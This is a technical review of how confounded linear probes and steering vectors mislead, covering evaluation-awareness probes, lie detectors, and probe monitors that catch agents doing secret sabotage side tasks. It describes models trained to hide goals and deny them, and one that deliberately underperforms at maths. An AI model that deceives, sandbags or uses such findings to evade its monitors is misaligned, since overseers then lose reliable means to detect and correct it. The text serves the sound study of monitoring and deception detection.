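Reading the target separately from the nuisance requires a direction other than u. The direction u − cv works because its dot product with v is zero, so the nuisance doesn't affect the reading. But using this direction weakens the target's signal relative to the noise, multiplying it by √(1 − c²), which is 0.92 for an overlap of 0.4 but only 0.6 for an overlap of 0.8.

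Trained probes partly reduce their sensitivity to the nuisance without any correction. With balanced data, σ = 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4, the Fisher direction has a sensitivity of 0.22, about half that of the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this tilt away from a second feature as a weakness of logistic regression, because the goal there is to find the direction along which a model represents truth. The tilt is an advantage when the goal is only a score that the nuisance does not affect.

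### Why a high AUROC is no protection

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a very short argument for why decodability cannot detect the problem. Compare the two scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

Under s₂, every text with the target scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores rank all texts with the target above all texts without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. When the nuisance changes but the target stays the same, only s₂ changes. The worked example above uses α = 0.8.

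With noise, AUROC can even be higher for the worse score. Let σ = 0.5 again, with u and v at right angles and ρ = 0.9 in both the training and held-out texts. A score that uses only u has an AUROC of 0.92, while the difference of means reaches 0.95 because the nuisance usually matches the label and so helps to predict it. A researcher who chooses the probe with the highest AUROC on these held-out texts would therefore choose the confounded one. The AUROC of the difference of means falls to 0.82 on texts where the nuisance and the label are unrelated, and to 0.59 on texts where they are opposed.

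Some standard checks on probes miss this too. Abdelwahab and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels to confirm that the accuracy depended on a real link between activations and labels. A probe that relies on layout would pass that check, since layout also has a real link to the labels.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to show how misleading a probe's accuracy can be. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 horse-free images that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those 50 images from other horse-free ones, so its training data contained no horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, these second probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles).

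Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that 74% accuracy is possible without any example of the concept. They also infer that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The images that a probe wrongly classifies as containing the concept lie, by construction, far along its direction. A second probe would therefore recover much of that direction even if the first probe's direction represented only the concept and its errors came only from noise.

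Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they too measure things they can't observe directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished convergent evidence, which shows that a test agrees with other measures of the same trait, from discriminant evidence, which shows that it does not also measure some other trait. A mathematics test should agree with other mathematics tests, but among pupils who are equally good at mathematics, faster readers should not get higher marks. Mathematical ability and reading speed may still be correlated across the whole school, because the requirement applies only when mathematical ability is held fixed. A probe's AUROC is convergent evidence, and most probing studies offer little discriminant evidence.

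### Klein's experiment

Klein collected discriminant evidence for many probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, using four pairs of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two pairs came from Amazon product reviews, and both had negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation (words such as "not" and "never") in one pair and use of the first person ("I", "my" or "we") in the other.

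Klein resampled the texts so that target and nuisance agreed with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and trained the probes on samples of 2,000 texts. Each probe took as input the average activation over all tokens at one of seven layers. At each layer, Klein trained one difference-of-means probe, five logistic regressions with different penalties, and four versions of partial least squares, which builds a few directions from how strongly activations vary together with the label. These 70 standard probes per pair did not use nuisance labels. Klein trained another 35 probes, called erased probes, after removing from the activations the average difference that the nuisance makes within each target class.

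The test used texts rewritten so that only the nuisance changed. People had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made the changes, for instance by swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in a biography, or by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which one was edited. Klein kept a pair only if both models judged the target unchanged and the writing no less fluent, and if the nuisance had changed (checked with a word list for the Amazon reviews). Klein kept between 41% and 93% of the edits, depending on the pair of attributes.

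The measure is the one from the worked example:

nuisance sensitivity = (average change in s when only N flips) / (average gap in s between target classes).

The change is positive if it moves the score towards the class that the nuisance accompanied in training. The gap is measured on texts in which the two attributes are unrelated. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that flipping the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class does. As a baseline, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms. These placebo edits typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

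The table shows the results for training texts in which target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. It covers only standard probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one, within a margin of 0.01. Each cell gives the number or range for Qwen first, then Gemma.

| Target / nuisance | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Their nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| service / food | 0.966; 0.979 | 9; 8 | 0.54–0.83; 0.25–0.63 |
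| surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.998; 0.998 | 65; 61 | 0.09–0.42; 0.11–0.33 |
| negative sentiment / negation | 0.992; 0.994 | 45; 60 | 0.03–0.12; 0.02–0.11 |
| negative sentiment / first person | 0.993; 0.994 | 27; 49 | 0.11–0.22; 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, 65 of the 70 standard occupation probes had the same near-perfect accuracy. Changing a person's gender moved the score of one of them by 9% of the distance between nurse and surgeon, and the score of another by 42%. The 90% agreement is close to that in the original collection, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. With the restaurant reviews, rewriting only the reviewer's opinion of the food could move a "service" score most of the way from one class to the other.

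Choosing a more accurate probe did not reliably reduce nuisance sensitivity. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 and changed sign between the pairs. Checking that a probe responds to its target did not rule out nuisance sensitivity either. On the restaurant reviews, every probe with an AUROC close to the best responded to edits of the service opinion by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap, but across the training conditions these probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

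One possible reason for such differences is that models store the same information more than once. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender and profession in BERT's activations on the same collection of biographies. The directions identified by logistic regression contained all the gender information a linear probe could detect, but removing those directions left much of it in the activations. A concept-erasure method found different directions that contained the information just as fully, and removing them left almost none. Directions that predict a label equally well need not carry the same amount of the nuisance variable.

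### Is the training data to blame?

The two Amazon pairs can be compared directly. In the original reviews, 64% of negative reviews contain a negation but only 30% of positive ones do, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). If probes picked up a nuisance because it is linked to the target in ordinary language, they should pick up negation far more than the first person.

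Klein found the opposite. Under the same 90% agreement, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of this gap comes from negation's lower starting point. After training on balanced texts, removing a negation moved the scores slightly towards negative sentiment, perhaps because replacing "not good" with "bad" makes a complaint stronger. The increases over balanced training are much closer, at 0.11 to 0.16 for the first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. On either measure, a correlation that a researcher builds into a dataset is enough to create the dependence, even if the correlation doesn't exist in natural language.

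Balancing the training texts removed most of the probes' sensitivity to the confounders. For gender, negation and the first person, the sensitivity of the most accurate probes dropped to within 0.08 of zero. For food it dropped to between 0.02 and 0.28 on Qwen, but these are averages in which shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Regardless of direction, food edits still moved the service score by a median of 0.25 of the gap, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, though the placebo edits changed fewer words.

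The remaining effect probably comes from the overlap. On the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, and this geometry predicted the food sensitivity of the balanced difference of means with an average error of 0.11. To isolate the mechanism, Klein generated artificial 256-dimensional activations from the same equation, h = Tu + Nv + noise, where the exact effect of flipping N is known. With u and v at right angles, sensitivity rose from about 0 at ρ = 0.5 to about 0.75 at ρ = 0.9, close to the formula's value of 0.8. With balanced data and increasing overlap, the sensitivity of the standard probes rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03. The overlap also affected logistic probes in this noisy artificial setting. It affected them much less on the restaurant reviews, where the target is easier to read, which is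 consistent with the Fisher formula.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, with the right method, spurious correlates may not matter much unless the correlation is almost complete. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and raised the correlation between two attributes in the training data step by step. Probes identified their concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that.

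The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For balanced binary attributes, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 0.75, and at ρ = 0.7 Klein's most accurate probes on Qwen also showed little sensitivity to negation (at most 0.03), the first person (0.08) or gender (0.14). Food was again the exception, at 0.15 to 0.54. The studies also use different measures. Mueller and colleagues correlated each probe's score with the true labels, and a moderate nuisance barely changes that correlation. If T and N are balanced and unrelated, the correlation between T + αN and T is 1/√(1 + α²), which is still 0.98 for α = 0.2 and 0.93 for α = 0.4.

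### Choosing a better probe, and what it costs

Rewriting texts is laborious, so Klein tested whether labels for the nuisance are enough to pick a better probe. One rule selects the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as those about female surgeons and male nurses. Passing this stress test isn't enough to validate a probe, because a score that depends only on the nuisance, with its sign reversed, would pass perfectly. The table gives the selected probe's nuisance sensitivity at 90% agreement, again for Qwen and then Gemma.

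| Nuisance | Highest AUROC overall | Highest AUROC where the two disagree | Same rule, erased probes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.69; 0.41 | 0.54; 0.26 | 0.34; 0.11 |
| gender | 0.22; 0.24 | 0.13; 0.14 | 0.03; 0.02 |
| negation | 0.04; 0.04 | 0.04; 0.03 | 0.00; 0.00 |
| first person | 0.17; 0.10 | 0.11; 0.08 | 0.07; 0.04 |

When choosing among the standard probes, the rule lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012. When the pool also included erased probes, the rule always selected one, and average AUROC fell by at most 0.007. For these four pairs, a large part of the problem was therefore avoidable with almost no loss in AUROC.

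Reducing a probe's sensitivity to the nuisance can lower its accuracy more than this. In a fifth setting, the target was toxicity in online comments, and the nuisance was whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. Klein reports this setting only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits. After training with 90% agreement between the two, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Selecting an erased probe on Qwen reduced the sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 but lowered the AUROC by 0.034. Toxicity was harder to decode than the other targets, so the nuisance had been contributing more to the accuracy.

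The edits are the weakest part of the study. gpt-oss-120b wrote all of them except those for the restaurant reviews and was also one of the two judges, whose decisions agreed only poorly to moderately. A check against existing human labels for the restaurant reviews was fairly encouraging, since 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all those judged, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. When Klein planted errors in accepted edits, both judges missed a reversed opinion at most 8% of the time, but they missed a change in the strength of an opinion 16% to 18% of the time. Two other language models considered 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits faulty, so the negation figures are the least reliable. The ranking of the probes stayed much the same whichever judge's verdicts Klein used. The size of the effect depended much on the filter only for the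 restaurant reviews.

The study tests only linear probes, and its results show what a probe's score responds to in a text, not whether the model uses the probe's direction. Each test also covers only one nuisance variable, which someone had to identify first. An occupation probe that ignores gender might still respond to the length of a biography or to the country where the person trained. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) encountered this limit with truthfulness probes. Separating truth from two suspected confounders improved the probe considerably, but the remaining errors suggested that there were other confounders.

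## What do probes for evaluation awareness and lying detect?

Developers would like to use probes as monitors, for example to tell whether a model has recognized a safety test or whether an agent is lying about its work. Such a probe has to work on texts unlike those it was trained on. In 2026, several groups re-examined probes for evaluation awareness and lying, using data that separates the target from the features that usually accompany it.

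### A chat message in exam layout

Devbunova's exam questions were tests with exam layout, and her chat messages were neither, so she added the two missing combinations to separate layout from purpose. She used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, which gave her prompts with exam layout that were not tests. She took tests without exam layout from the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset built to test reasoning about conversations.

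She then trained logistic-regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from exam questions and ordinary chat messages. The paired probe learned from all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Assigned purpose | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
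|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | test | exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | test | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | help | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages, rewritten | help | exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorts the four groups by layout, whatever their assigned purpose. Other layers gave nearly the same result. Tone doesn't explain the sorting, because when DeepSeek-V3 gave the chat messages a formal, academic tone without exam layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

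At first, an error in the rewriting hid part of the effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered the question it had just written, and the standard probe labelled only 55–70% of those early versions as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%, probably because the exam questions in the training data end without an answer.

The rewritten messages still leave a doubt, because turning a request into a four-option question changes more than its layout. It replaces something a user wanted with something that has a right answer, so a reader might reasonably take the result for a test.

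### Did the paired probe learn the purpose or the sources?

Devbunova concludes from the paired probe that a linear probe can learn a prompt's context when layout no longer predicts that context. But each of the four groups still comes from a different source, and she tested the probe on a held-out 20% of those same groups.

A linear probe could succeed at this task without detecting a concept. A flat boundary can divide four points into any two sets if the points do not all lie in one plane, and the activations here have 4,096 dimensions. So if each source forms a tight cluster, a probe can put any two of the four on the "evaluation" side. It might do equally well on a meaningless grouping, such as exam questions and chat messages against MuTual lines and rewritten messages. Training a probe on that grouping would be a simple way to test how strongly the paired probe's accuracy supports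 the claim that it detects a concept.

The 100% on MuTual is the most suspicious figure. Devbunova kept only the first line of each test item's dialogue, which she calls an approximation. That line contains little or nothing that tests a model, so the probe probably recognized it by some other feature of the dataset, possibly length. Devbunova matched the ordinary chat messages to the exam questions in length, but the MuTual lines are shorter and the rewritten messages slightly longer. As a result, the "evaluation" prompts tend to be shorter within each layout.

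She also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. The paired probe, which was not trained on either source, labelled none of the prompts as evaluation. A harmful request written for a test may look exactly like one from a real user, so the model may have been unable to distinguish them. Still, this was the only test on new sources, and it does not support the idea that the probe learned the purpose of prompts.

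Statistical correction can't separate the effects of source and label when each label comes from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using 250 questions for each type, drawn from a different benchmark. Accuracy reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. They then used a regression to predict each activation from the source, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. Probes trained on the remainder were about 33.5% accurate, which is chance for three classes, and Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation.

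That conclusion doesn't follow, because each type of reasoning has its own benchmark. Subtracting whatever the source predicts therefore makes the three class averages almost equal, no matter why they differed. Accuracy would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may remove genuine signal. No deductive question came from the inductive benchmark, which violates positivity, so no analysis of these 750 questions can separate the effect of reasoning type from that of source.

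### When layout is the model's own evidence

Whether layout is a nuisance variable depends on what the probe is meant to detect. It is one if the target is the prompt's actual purpose. But evaluation awareness usually means that the model recognizes a test, which it can do only from cues in the text. Lettered options are good evidence of a test. If the model relies on them, layout is a cause of the recognition, and a probe that responds to layout could be correctly detecting how the model classifies the prompt, even when that classification is wrong.

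Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They had open models classify prompts as evaluation or deployment, and 24 of 37 beat chance on ordinary transcripts. On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, dropped from 0.644 on transcripts to 0.491 on these prompts. It did very well on real exam questions but classified almost none of the rewritten chat messages correctly. On those messages, the model's own answers match the standard probe's outputs but not the paired probe's.

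Small models also tend to name such cues when they explain their classifications. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited layout or artificial-looking content more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for models with around 12 billion. Singh and Chaudhary point out that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

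This agreement doesn't prove that the probe detects a belief, because the model could represent a prompt's layout without inferring anything from it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested whether a probe's score matched the model's reply on individual prompts. It used six models and a probe built from its 16 matched pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announces "a real user" and the other "an AI evaluator". The score barely correlated with whether the reply showed any sign of recognizing a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions. However, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no such sign, which left little variation for any probe to track.

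The same probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. However, the test prompts and conversations again came from different sources, the honesty benchmark MASK and the WildChat collection of user chats. Clean training data do not make an AUROC easier to interpret when the test classes differ in topic and style.

The most favourable evidence that models have a hidden representation of being tested has a similar problem. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset and then tested it on paraphrases. The paraphrases cut Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, and they infer that the internal representation persists. However, the dataset contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property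 of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that a classifier that only counts words separates the dataset's 400 items with an AUROC of 0.993. Paraphrasing preserves subject matter, so a probe that relied on subject matter would also keep a high AUROC.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Even when the prompts don't differ in source, someone has to choose the words that tell the model it is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and put each around identical tasks. Each pairing of an evaluation framing with an ordinary-use framing gives a difference of means, so each of ten open models had 36 directions for what is supposedly one concept.

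Two directions built with the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built with different pairs of framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. The direction therefore depends heavily on the wording of the framings and very little on the tasks.

A cosine of 0.37 is still far more than chance, since two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part that all wordings share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the framing as ordinary use. These shares explain the average cosine. Of the 35 other directions, five have the same evaluation framing as a given direction and five have the same ordinary framing, so the expected average is

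0.273 + (5/35) × (0.399 + 0.315) = 0.375.

Two directions with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. The shared part could be a representation of being tested or something else the six evaluation framings have in common.

The choice of wording can reverse the measured relationship between evaluation awareness and model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that awareness grows with size, while Manek (2026) found that it falls. Noël used the same measure of awareness, the distance of a direction's AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When one evaluation framing was paired with three different ordinary framings, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 combinations of framings, the correlation was positive 21 times and negative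 15 times.

Each wording gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test items. The slope is therefore a stable property of the wording on these models, even though correlations over only four models might look like noise. Two other model families also produced both positive and negative slopes.

To see what would make such comparisons dependable, Noël used a formula from the theory of psychological measurement. If k is the number of wordings and n the number of blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

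V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/k + V(model × items)/n + V(rest)/(kn)].

V(model) is the variance due to real differences between models. V(model × wording) measures how much these differences change with the wording, and it was 13.4 times as large as the corresponding term for items. With one wording and one block of items, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The exact values are based on four models and differed in the other two families, but reliability there was still far below the conventional standard of 0.80.

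Even a meaningless direction also gets a positive score, because researchers take the best layer and count deviations in either direction. Noël made such directions from Manek's published pairs by randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as the evaluation prompt. These directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values. Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better. Subtracting the score expected from choosing the best layer lowered their correlation with model size only from 0.600 to 0.561, but Noël could not test meaningless directions on their models.

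### Truth, obedience and other explanations for a lie detector

Researchers can check whether a statement is true, so lying seems easier to probe for than evaluation awareness. But false statements also differ from true ones in other ways. A chat model usually assigns them lower probability, and making them often breaks an instruction.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, in situations where these associations do not hold. Three models answered 1,486 factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The study counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said as an assistant. Whether role-play can be lying is debatable, but users receive the same falsehood either way.

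In this first test the instructions alone reveal the label, since every false answer follows a prompt that sets up a character. For a second test the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against one rival explanation each:

- For likelihood, a game awards points for wrong answers, and after many rounds the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one.
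- For persona belief, the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between the correct "(13)" and the incorrect "[11]".

The table lists each probe by its training data and gives its AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. The third row is the researchers' own probe.

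| Training data | Own prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| the same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| the same, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
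| a similar contrast, with another fitting method | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

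An AUROC near zero is as informative as one near 1. A value of 0.07 means the probe ranked a false answer in the right brackets above a true answer in the wrong brackets in 93% of comparisons. All but the last of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and that last probe often ranked answers backwards on the other tests.

The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The artificial insertion of an answer that the model would not have given probably doesn't explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.99 when the researchers inserted both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt.

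The second and third rows show the effect of changing the training data. The researchers supplemented the chat-format statements with questions that came with instructions to answer falsely, such as an order to say "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both answers, labeled only by whether they are true. This raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.11 to 1.00 on the same two topics as before, even though truth and obedience were not balanced in the training data and conflict in only one of three equally weighted formats. In the other two, the user asks for a fact, so a false statement also fails to do what the user asked.

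As the researchers say, the perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because they designed the new data to break those associations. The character test is more independent, and there the new probe averaged at least 0.90 on all three models. Some individual scores were much lower, such as 0.69 on Gemma 3 27B when the shared character was a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

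Likelihood, persona belief and compliance also do not account for every failure. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the tests for all three, but only 0.17 after a shared character prompt, so some other attribute must have caused this failure.

### Many narrow probes or one broad dataset

If each kind of deception has its own confounders, one response is to train a separate probe for each kind. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B by pairing factual statements with "honest" and "dishonest" instructions. As with evaluation awareness, wording mattered most, with the wording of the instructions accounting for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer.

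With the standard wording, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Picking the best-matched type of deception for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a probe for the specific threat they face. Part of the gain to 0.797 is luck, though, because they picked the best type for each dataset using results on the test data. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, far above any probe trained on other data.

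Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took the opposite approach and built one very broad dataset. FIBS, short for Falsehoods in Broad Settings, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, from simple questions to deception games between agents. No family has more than 8,000 transcripts. True and false cases are equally common, and the researchers controlled for transcript length and number of messages. Five families contain falsehoods that a model generated itself. The researchers added replies the model had not written to these families, so that a probe could not use the model's own style as a shortcut.

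About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation with an honest or deceptive answer and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The final reply can be yes or no, which gives four combinations. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and "no" is the reverse, so neither the earlier answer nor the final word predicts the label by itself. This design works because the transcript determines the label. That is not the case for evaluation awareness, since the same text can be a test on one occasion and a real request on another.

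Breadth should help because it dilutes nuisances that are specific to one family. Suppose that each of 28 equally large families has a different nuisance that correlates perfectly with the label. In the difference of means over the whole dataset, each of these nuisances has a weight of 1/28, or about 0.04, while the target and any nuisance shared by all 28 families keep their full weight of 1.

The variety of examples matters more than their number. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had nearly 130,000 examples, more than any other in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, but scored 0.03 on the compliance test for Llama. Among the 28 families of FIBS, however, detection of sabotage kept improving as the training data grew to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts.

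Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions for a harmful side task. After each action they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed

score = s("No") − s("Yes").

Anything in the transcript that shifts both scores equally cancels out, so each transcript serves as its own control. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, and 98.0% on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6% but cost much more to run. With false alarms limited to 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

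The innocent steps include those that an agent took before it started its side task, so a probe that only detected the secret instructions, an obvious rival explanation, would have raised false alarms on those steps. The comparison with the monitors is less fair, because they were not given the agent's instructions or reasoning, while the agent's activations can contain traces of both. The agent's own yes-or-no answer is a fairer baseline, and the best probe also beat it at the same false-alarm rate.

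A harder test used models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can give the same denial, which is a lie from one and the truth from the other, so the text can't distinguish them. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. But training a model on a goal might also leave traces unrelated to lying, which the probe could detect instead. Some evidence on this comes from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to study how the probe responds to different personas. The model promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, only to enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. The weights and the denied goal were the same in both cases, so familiarity with the topic can't explain the difference.

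The results were weaker for some of the eight models with hidden goals, with an AUROC of 63% for one that deliberately fails at mathematics. The median over all eight was 90.8%, about the same as the 91.3% obtained by measuring how strongly each model leaned towards admitting or denying that it had lied.

This is a good case for training monitors on broad, balanced data. The probes worked on long agent transcripts that hardly resembled their training data, which a cue from one family would not explain. But a cue common to many families could have carried over, so it is still unclear which property the probes detect. Most of the training transcripts and the main sabotage tests use a follow-up question, and on BashArena the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false alarms. Running these probes on the bracket and character tests would show whether broad data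 alone was enough to separate truth from obedience.

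## Do steering and ablation remove the confounding?

A probe that responds to the wrong attribute gives a misleading score but does not change the model's answers. Steering does change them, and because each prompt serves as its own control, the measured change is a valid estimate of the effect of adding the scaled steering vector αv. It may not be the effect of the concept v is named after, because v usually comes from unrandomized examples and may also contain attributes that vary with the concept.

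### The effect of a mixed vector

A steering vector computed as a difference of means picks up the nuisance just as a probe does:

v = u + (2ρ − 1)v_N,

where u and v_N are the contributions of target and nuisance, and ρ is the probability that the two agree. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses more requests when it recognizes a test. The researcher computes v from test prompts and ordinary prompts in which purpose and exam layout agree 90% of the time. Suppose also that adding u alone would raise the refusal rate by 4 percentage points, that adding v_N alone would raise it by 20, and that the effects add up. Steering with v then raises refusals by

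4 + 0.8 × 20 = 20 points,

and 16 of the 20 come from the layout.

The researcher sees only the total effect. Repeating the experiment on new requests would give 20 points again, a larger α would give a larger effect, and a random vector of the same length might have no effect. The results would be the same if the whole effect came from u.

A clinical trial of sweetened coffee has the same limitation. If a coin toss decides who drinks it and who drinks water, the trial gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of sweetened coffee on body weight. But it can't show how much of that effect is due to the sugar, because the sugar and the coffee are assigned together.

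Balancing the examples does remove the nuisance's contribution to v, which then equals u. Any overlap between u and v_N matters less for steering than for probing, because adding u imitates the shift that the target itself produces in a text's activation, including the overlap. But researchers can only balance the nuisances they have thought of.

### Tight steering

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) states formally what a clean steering experiment requires. The paper studies how texts affect readers, for example whether people react differently to a more civil comment at a council meeting. The researchers steer a language model with a feature from a sparse autoencoder while it writes many versions of a comment. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from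 a large learned dictionary.

Let T be 1 for texts in which the feature turns out strong and 0 for texts in which it turns out weak. Let X⊥ stand for everything else in the text that could affect the reader's response Y. The difference between the average responses to the two groups equals the effect of T if

X⊥ has the same distribution when T = 1 as when T = 0.

Feldman and colleagues call this tight steering. They think it may be unrealistic, because a push strong enough to change the target will probably change related features too. In the refusal example, steering with v is not tight because it also pushes the activation towards exam layout.

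Adjusting for the rest of the text violates positivity again, since a complete description of a text reveals T. Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for a reduced description X̃ that leaves both values of T possible, and they prove that the estimate is off by at most 2Lδ. Here δ is the largest distance, among texts with the same X̃, between the distributions of X⊥ in the two groups, and L is the most that the expected response can change per unit of distance. With L = 3 points and δ = 0.5, for example, the error is at most 3 points.

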